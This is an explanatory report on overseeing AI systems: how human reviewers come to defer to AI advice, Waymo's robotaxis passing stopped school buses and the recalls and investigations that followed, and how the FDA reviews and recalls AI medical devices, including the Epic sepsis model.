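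Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who did this were less likely to repeat wrong advice, and the benefit came mostly when the AI was wrong. In the skin-condition experiment described by Columbia DBMI, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. Forming a full judgement first would take much of the time that AI is supposed to save, but the hospital could ask nurses to record only whether a message is urgent before they open the draft.

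Warnings about particular answers can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on scores from three other models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. The ratings won't flag mistakes that the other models share.

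Limiting how much each person reviews is a sensible response to overload, although the evidence for it is less direct. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, but they did not test these measures. A company that sets a limit also has to decide what happens to outputs beyond it, because letting them through automatically would reduce the reviewers' workload without protecting users.

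Companies need to measure reviewers' accuracy because reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI coding agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They tended to run generic checks that could not reveal the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

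A company can measure how often a reviewer clears harmful outputs by planting known cases in the queue. Suppose it mixes 100 known harmful outputs into the reviewer's 2,088 flags and ensures that none of them can reach a user. This doubles the share of harmful outputs in the queue to 8.7 percent. If the reviewer clears 20 of the 100, the true error rate on similar cases is probably between 13 and 29 percent, so about 12 to 26 of the 90 real harmful outputs would pass. If that is too many for the most dangerous kinds of output, the company can automatically block flagged outputs of those kinds and let the reviewer decide on the rest.

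## Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In an ambiguous situation, a car can send a question to a remote assistant, a person in an office who gives advice but does not steer. In January 2026 one of these assistants gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, Texas, and the car drove past it while children were boarding. By then the local school district had been recording Waymo's cars doing this for months, and Waymo had recalled its software once.

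### Atlanta and Austin in autumn 2025

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm. Other drivers generally have to stop and wait until the bus driver turns the signals off. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station, WXIA-TV, aired video of the incident.

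The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an evaluation on October 17 based on one incident, which it took from a media report and described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

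Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses, mostly in Austin. On November 20, the school district's lawyers sent Waymo a list of 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. The letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes a video of a car passing a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

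### How the fault got through

Waymo's engineers found a cause in October. The company designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This design had not caused the problem until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo explained this in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

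Before a release, Waymo's engineers run the software in simulation, test it in selected situations on a closed course and drive it on public roads. The company assembles the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk where they will operate. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes this approach. People decide whether to release the software, and the automated tests are one input to that decision.

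Waymo has not published the tests that the August release passed, so outsiders can only infer from the fault why the tests may have missed it. A car with this fault does stop for the bus, or at least slows down, so a test that ends once the car has stopped would miss it. A test that only counts collisions would also miss it, because Waymo reports that none occurred. To catch the fault, a test has to keep the simulated car waiting beside the flashing lights long enough for the software to calculate that the car is in the way, and count moving off as a failure even when the road looks clear.

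Tests built around crashes can easily miss a legal duty. Someone who drives slowly and carefully past a stopped school bus on an empty street still breaks the law, which exists because a child may step out from behind the bus.

Simulated tests would catch the fault only if the encounters resembled real ones closely enough to trigger it and the grader marked the car as failing when it didn't keep waiting. Meeting those conditions was probably harder than running enough tests. If Waymo's cars in Austin met 500 stopped school buses a week (an invented figure), the district's 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 0.3 percent. By the 3/n rule, about 1,000 encounters without a violation would be enough to rule out a rate that high, and a simulator can easily run that many.

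Waymo's monitoring after release worked, but slowly. It picked up the first known incident on September 22, and engineers later noticed that the rate was rising. On October 30, more than five weeks after the first incident, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17.

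The district's lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo assured them that software updates were in place. Those five are limited evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it and some of the cars may have been running the old version. The later violations are harder to explain this way. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by December 1, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 violations by mid-January.

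### A recall with nothing to bring back

The district had demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office followed up on this demand in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). She asked whether Waymo had stopped operating during those hours or planned to, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall for the fix, but she did not order it to do any of these things.

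Waymo kept its cars running. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its recent changes had already made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. But it agreed to a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which it filed on December 10.

In American law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice that a product has a safety defect or breaks a federal standard, and it carries a duty to fix the problem. Waymo had finished updating its 3,067 recalled robotaxis three weeks before it filed the notice, so the filing didn't change how they drove. Waymo also had no customers to notify, because it owns all the cars. The word "recall" suggests cars going back to a garage, and Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) wrongly reported that this recall had removed the robotaxis from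 the road.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo has since said it favours further discussion of recall procedures for self-driving software that changes over time. Waymo has a point, since much of the recall form deals with dealers, owners and reimbursement. But the filing made public the cause of the fault, the dates and the number of cars. It also committed Waymo to a specific remedy, which let NHTSA later ask whether it had worked.

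### The remote assistant's answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another driver passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended arms, followed by one more car.

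This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The account is preliminary. The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026 and has not determined a probable cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

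The January incident seems different from the fault behind Waymo's earlier recall. The car stopped and moved only after a person gave it wrong information. An update that stops cars from driving off to clear the road could therefore have worked perfectly without preventing this incident.

Experiments on people who check AI output give good reason to expect occasional mistakes from a human reviewer like the assistant. The bigger problem is that one mistake was enough for the car to pass the bus. A wrong "no" sends the car past a bus with children around it, which is far worse than the needless wait caused by a wrong "yes". Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, and accept some delays. This may not help if the picture is poor, because both assistants could make the same mistake, and the NTSB has not yet described what they can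 see.

In a letter dated December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria that the software or an assistant uses to decide whether a car may proceed. The answers were due on January 20, eight days after the incident in Austin. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants.

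### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original evaluation and opened a recall query, which examines whether the fix in an earlier recall was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, by St-Pierre's account. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the date on which Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

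This proves that the problem continued, but it is weak evidence of whether the fix helped, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to November 17 and 30 more in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. The real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that examines the agency's filing.

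NHTSA also defined the behaviour more broadly than Waymo did in its recall. The agency's December letter covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, is doing so or is just finishing. Some of the later incidents may therefore have had other causes, as the one on January 12 apparently did. The query is meant to establish those causes and to judge the remedy.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not verify this. Citations are also an incomplete measure, because someone has to film the car and then decide to issue one. The first incident that Waymo traced to the August release did not lead to a citation.

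If the claim is true, though, it is fairly strong evidence that the cars now behave better. At the rate the Austin district reported in autumn 2025, Waymo would have had about 30 violations there in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the start of November. Even at a fifth of that rate, it would have had six on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 400. This assumes that the district was still filming and citing cars as before, and that Waymo was running a similar service near the district's buses.

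Better behaviour since March would not answer NHTSA's question either, because violations continued after the November fix and later changes may explain any improvement. NHTSA could reasonably conclude both that the remedy Waymo declared in December was inadequate and that the cars are now much improved. The agency could end the query by demanding a new or wider recall, but opening it was not a finding against Waymo.

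### What the bus cameras recorded

Outsiders usually depend on the developer for evidence of how a product behaves after release, but Austin's school district had its own videos from bus cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Waymo did not control what the videos showed or who saw them. They gave the district grounds to dispute Waymo's assurance within about two weeks. Education Week (2026) reports that the NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, after the district had documented 23 incidents, all recorded by the bus cameras.

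The camera footage does not show why a car moved. On January 12, the cameras recorded the car driving off, but not the question and answer exchanged between the car and an office in Michigan. Violation counts do not give a failure rate either, because they leave out the times a Waymo car waited correctly. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of every incident, including any part played by remote assistants, and for an explanation of each decision the software made.

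The public may never see most of this. In the public copy of Waymo's reply to a separate NHTSA inquiry about school zones, the spaces for answers are blank. The published counts for school buses are also hard to reconcile. Waymo linked 12 citations, all dated between September 25 and November 14, to the fault in its August release. The district had counted 19 violations by November 20, and NHTSA listed eight citations from Austin in its November 2026 filing. Some violations may not have led to citations, and some of the 19 may have had a different cause from the one Waymo fixed.

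### Human drivers pass school buses too

Austin's school district reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the same school year, and officials said that human drivers committed the vast majority. On East Oltorf Street, people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. Waymo also reports 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, a reduction of about 92 percent. None of the school bus incidents in its recall report led to a collision. (In January 2026 a Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, but federal agencies are examining that separately.)

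These points count seriously in Waymo's favour, because replacing a city's worst drivers with robotaxis might protect more children. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so comparing thousands of violations with 24 does not show which group drives more safely. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company gave no figures in its filing.

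Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving cars, does not accept a good average as proof of safety. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the legal scholar William Widen argue that driverless cars must also respect legal and ethical constraints. Koopman has long criticised validation that relies on accumulating miles, because each unusual situation is rare but there are so many kinds that cars will keep encountering new ones after release.

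The school bus cases support the first criticism better than the second. Stopped school buses are common and learner drivers study them, so Waymo could have written the test in advance. By March 2026 the company was working with the Austin school district on tests with school buses to better understand their lights and stop arms, which it could have done before the August release.

Waymo's August software release put the same fault into about 3,000 cars, whereas one person's mistake around a school bus doesn't change how other people drive. The repair reached all the cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers.

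### Who could have stopped the cars

NHTSA does not approve cars or their software before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency steps in if it suspects a defect. Some states, including California, require a permit for a driverless service, but that is different from examining every software release. When Waymo's cars began passing school buses, several bodies could respond:

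| Body | Evidence available to it | Powers | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | Video from its own buses | Citations, and possible legal action | Issued $300 tickets and demanded a halt during school hours |
| NHTSA | Documents, test results and video that it can require Waymo to produce | Fines for withholding information, court action, and a recall order if it finds a safety defect | Opened an evaluation, then a recall query |
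| NTSB | Evidence from the district and Waymo, both parties to its investigation | Findings and recommendations, which are not binding | Published a preliminary account |
| Waymo's safety committees | The company's own data and tests | Fixes, limits on service, withdrawal of cars | Approved a fix and later a recall |

The district had the best early evidence but the least power. A $300 ticket for each of the 24 violations would have totaled $7,200. NHTSA warned Waymo that failing to answer its December letter properly could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. In that letter, the agency demanded Waymo's tests and simulations concerning school buses, including drafts, and the procedures that could lead the company to ground its fleet. Few external auditors of AI companies get such access, but NHTSA used its power only after the cars had been passing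 buses for weeks.

Only Waymo could stop the cars at once, and it has limited its service over a different fault. In 2026 it recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. It did not yet have a full remedy, so it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and NHTSA records that every affected car had these interim changes by April 20. The Austin district had asked for a similar precaution, but it would have restricted service more, since the proposed hours added up to more than eight a day and included both rush hours. Waymo also believed by then that it had fixed the school bus problem, whereas it had no full remedy for the flooding fault. But the continuing violations gave it good reason to doubt the fix, and it could have tried a narrower restriction, such as keeping empty cars off streets with bus stops at pick-up times.

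In June 2026 Waymo issued another recall, of nearly 4,000 robotaxis that might drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). These repeated recalls strengthen the case for some check before release. But a single approval when the service launched would not have caught the school bus fault, which arrived in a later update. If a regulator had to approve every update, it might have caught the August release, but it could also have delayed the November fix while children were crossing in front of the cars.

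A lighter rule would require companies to run a published set of traffic-law tests on every release and send the results to NHTSA, but would let them release the software without waiting for approval. One test could put a car beside a stopped school bus with the bus's lights flashing for several minutes, and the software would fail if the car moved during that time. Another could give the car a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

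## AI medical devices and their recalls

Waymo could install its August 2025 software without asking a regulator, but a company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell an AI program for reading chest X-rays in the United States, because the program is a medical device. By December 5, 2025, the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 devices that use AI, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Later recalls of such devices suggest some of the problems this review misses.

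### What a medical regulator asks

A general test suite measures how often a model gives the right answer, while a medical review starts from what the maker says the product is for. For example, the maker of a hypothetical program that marks possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might state its intended use as helping emergency doctors decide which images to read first. The maker would need much stronger evidence if the same model were meant to replace the radiologist.

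The maker also has to define the patient population, since a program that works on adults may fail on newborns. Even a program that finds every collapsed lung may have no clinical benefit if radiologists already read those images within minutes. The label has to give doctors the instructions, warnings and limits they need to use the program as intended.

Two other requirements, quality management and incident reporting, apply to the company as well as the product. Quality management covers the company's written procedures for design, testing, suppliers and complaints, which FDA inspectors can examine. Once a device is on sale, its maker has to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Doctors and nurses can report problems voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

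### Clearance by comparison with an older device

The FDA reviews these devices itself, whereas European law leaves most such assessments to private bodies. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide evidence that the device is safe and effective in its own right. But nearly all AI devices take an easier route called 510(k). In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 AI devices and found that 877 (97.1 percent) had taken this route and only two had gone through premarket approval.

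The 510(k) route works like this:

1. The maker chooses a predicate, which is a similar device already legally on the market.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use.
3. It compares the technology. If there are important differences, it has to show that they raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. Laboratory tests or stored images may be enough.
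4. If the FDA agrees, it declares the devices "substantially equivalent" and clears the new one for sale. If not, the maker can try a more demanding route.

This saves the maker of the tenth program for collapsed lungs from repeating work that others have done. But being equivalent only means being about as good as the predicate. Suppose each new program could find a share of collapsed lungs 2 percentage points lower than its predicate did and still count as equivalent. If the first program found 90 percent, then after five such steps a program might find only 80 percent, even though every comparison had looked acceptable. Windecker and colleagues also point out that FDA rules allow a maker to use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

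### Agreeing changes in advance

A device maker normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI devices, who may want to retrain their models every few months. Since 2022, federal law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker doesn't need another application to release changes that follow it.

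The maker of the X-ray program might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. It could commit to testing each new version on 1,000 images kept out of training, and to releasing that version only if it found at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs and raised no more false alarms than before. This is an automated pre-release test with thresholds that the regulator has agreed to in advance. The maker would need to submit a new application to extend the program to children, unless the FDA had accepted that change as part of the plan.

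A plan like this avoids much of the delay of reviewing every update, but it covers only changes that the maker foresaw. If the maker reuses the same 1,000 images for every version, it may gradually tune the program to those images. If the maker builds on another company's language model, that company may change the model without following the plan.

### How much clinical evidence is public

Windecker and colleagues searched the FDA's public documents for clinical performance studies, which test a device in a clinical setting. They found them for 505 of the 903 devices, or 55.9 percent. For another 24.1 percent of devices, the makers stated that they had done no such study, and for the rest they did not specify. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised trials, and about half of the 505 had no description of their design.

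Information about the patients studied was often missing too. Fewer than a third of the 505 studies had public information on men and women separately, and fewer than a quarter had it on age groups. The FDA may have seen more, because a public summary is shorter than the maker's application. But a hospital with mostly elderly patients has to choose a product based on the public information.

Evidence of clinical benefit is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three devices had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Requiring that kind of trial would be excessive for a program that measures the size of a heart chamber, but accuracy alone is weak evidence for a program that changes which patients get treated first.

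### Recalls soon after clearance

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. Seventy-nine events, or 43 percent, came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

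That percentage is an imperfect measure because Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault could count several times. Many of the devices were also new, which left little time for late recalls. A better measure is their estimate of the share of devices with no recall, which accounts for how long each device had been on sale. It was 96.6 percent after one year, 93.5 percent after three and 91.8 percent after five. First recalls were uncommon and most frequent in the first year, when about 3.4 percent of devices had one, compared with roughly 1.6 percent a year over the next two years and 0.9 percent a year over the two after that.

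A recall can mean a correction that leaves the product in use, as with Waymo's robotaxis. The figures omit software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so they probably undercount faults.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, told MedTech Dive that most of these devices don't need clinical studies, and called this "one of the most important drivers of the recalls".

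### Why this does not prove that missing studies cause recalls

Dai may be right, but the data do not establish it. One alternative explanation is hardware, since a scanner, unlike a program, can overheat or have a loose part. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Makers had recalled 43 of them, including 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1 percent of those that were software alone.

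An invented example shows how hardware could mislead us. Suppose makers recall 10 percent of scanners and 2 percent of programs, and clinical studies make no difference to either rate. Scanners, however, are less likely to have a study:

| | Without a study | Recalled | With a study | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 scanners | 150 | 15 | 50 | 5 |
| 600 programs | 150 | 3 | 450 | 9 |
| Total | 300 | 18 (6%) | 500 | 14 (2.8%) |

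Devices without a study have more than twice the recall rate of devices with one, even though a study would not have prevented any of the recalls. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, while Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and many other differences. In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, makers recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a study and 2.6 percent of those with one. For a typical device with no reported problems, their full model estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, but the ranges around those two estimates overlap almost entirely.

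Public companies made 53 percent of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch quickly. However, the largest scanner makers are public companies, and a big company may also be better at finding and reporting its faults, while a small firm that never checks its product after sale could have no recalls.

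Ren and colleagues also found that devices with reported use problems, such as doctors using them in ways the maker did not expect, had 3.33 times the hazard of recall (the rate of recall among devices not yet recalled). The 95 percent interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect (a ratio of 1) to a tenfold increase. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues counted a link as evidence of higher risk if it had at least an 80 percent probability of being positive, which is a fairly low threshold.

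Timing is another difficulty, because the analysis recorded whether anyone had reported a use problem by August 2024, even if the report came after the recall. Publicity about a recall can lead users to report problems. Some of the reports were also safety notices makers had issued in Europe, and the same fault may well lead to both a European notice and an American recall.

Incident reports are an unreliable way to detect problems with AI devices. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no entry in either of the two incident databases that Ren and colleagues searched. When an AI program misses a tumour, nothing physically breaks, so the doctor may never learn of the mistake.

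There is a case for clinical studies even without showing that a lack of them causes recalls. Most of the recall events in the study by Lee and colleagues involved wrong diagnoses or measurements, and a good clinical study can detect many such errors before sale. Lee and colleagues propose requiring tests on new patients, or issuing clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances seem better suited to low-risk products, because they let the products reach hospitals while the maker collects evidence from real use.

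### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used model for predicting sepsis shows what a clinical study by outsiders can find. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of American patients, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and it alerted staff when a score passed a set threshold.

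Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

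The team examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It sent alerts for nearly 7,000 stays, but only 12 percent of the alerts were correct, NEJM Journal Watch reports, which means about 6,100 false alarms, or about seven for every sepsis case it detected.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Its model also used antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, which is of little use to those doctors. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician acted. *Widely used AI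 tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

More tests of the same kind would not have exposed this, because the reference answers were wrong. Epic's test and the Michigan test used the same scores to measure different things.

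### What has changed since

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time an outside test broadly confirmed them.

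The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model found 60 percent of sepsis cases. These are approximate results per 1,000 visits, with the 2021 study for comparison:

| Site and version | Sepsis cases | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, first version | 66 | 22 | 44 | 160 |
| Michigan, second version | 41 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University, second version | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
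| Emory, second version | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth, second version | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

The two Michigan rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one left out some patients. The researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if there was no blood count yet, which excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count those as missed, the model found about 42 percent of all cases rather than 60 percent.

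The study also provides no evidence on whether the alerts save lives. Staff were already acting on the alerts during the study, so an alert may have led a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the second version, and that more than 100 organisations still used the first. Each hospital decides when to switch.

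### Why each hospital needs its own test

Outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model produced areas under the curve from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, which are probably the hospitals that most need early warning.

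The second version varies less, but a threshold from one hospital can still be wrong for another. To find 60 percent of cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 and Emory needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had fewer false alarms but missed more patients, and staff would have had no obvious way to notice.

Local clinical validation means testing a product on a hospital's own patients. The safest method is to have the model score patients for a while without alerting anyone, then compare the scores with the patients' outcomes. The hospital can use the results to choose an alert threshold and decide whether its staff can handle the alerts. It has to repeat the test after launch because patients, equipment and treatment change.

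A hospital's size limits how quickly it can measure a detection rate. Measuring a rate of about 60 percent to within 10 points either way takes around 92 sepsis cases, or 4,600 visits if 2 percent of visits involve sepsis. MetroHealth has that many visits in under three weeks. A small hospital with 20 visits a day would need almost eight months, and would do better to pool its results with similar hospitals.

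Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them. A hospital can switch off the alerts, but without local validation results it has little basis for deciding whether to do so.

### What the FDA no longer reviews

In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA classes software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device but treats many other programs for doctors more leniently. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, lists the four conditions Congress set for exempting such software. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that person check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

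The main change in January concerns software that gives only one recommendation. Such software fails the third condition, so it is still legally a device, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA could reverse this policy, which lawyers call enforcement discretion, without a new law.

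| What the software does | FDA position since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lists treatment options from guidelines and explains its basis | Not a device |
| Recommends one antibiotic for a doctor to consider | Device, but no enforcement |
| Estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from records and test results | Device, but no enforcement |
| Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours | Device, under FDA oversight |
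| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Device, but no enforcement |
| Analyses the scan itself | Device, under FDA oversight |
| Raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis | Device, under FDA oversight |

Products not subject to enforcement must still meet the remaining conditions. The FDA also relaxed its policy on wellness products and will not focus on some that measure blood glucose or similar indicators, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

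The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual for the agency to make changes of this size without asking for public comment. Lawyers disagree about how large the shift is. Cooley calls the updates incremental, while JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes a significant shift, partly because the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software a day later. The FDA reissued the January guidance on January 29, but it still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

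The case for leniency is reasonable, because a doctor who sees the guideline behind a recommendation can often judge it quickly, and full review would keep some useful tools off the market. But the exemption relies heavily on the doctor's judgment. The FDA recognises automation bias and keeps tools for urgent decisions under review because doctors then have little time to think. Extra time is a weaker safeguard than the guidance assumes, however. In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered trained physicians' scores even though they had about 12 minutes for each case.

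### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, does not fit these categories well. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. Doctors and patients can still use general chatbots for medical questions, because the FDA's role depends on a product's intended use.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might review such devices. The agency wants a new approach because methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, according to its statement quoted in Digital Health Insights. One idea is to assess the devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests first and then confirmation in clinical use. The FDA would also consider how independently the software acts and require more monitoring after sale for riskier products.

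The FDA's discussion paper has no legal force. It proposes no policy change and does not address whether the FDA has the authority to adopt its ideas, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) lists the discussion paper's 26 questions by subject, including AI agents and master files for the general models on which medical products are built. A master file would let a model's developer give the FDA confidential information that a device maker could rely on without seeing it. That could help the hospital's vendor, which has no access to the developer's test records.

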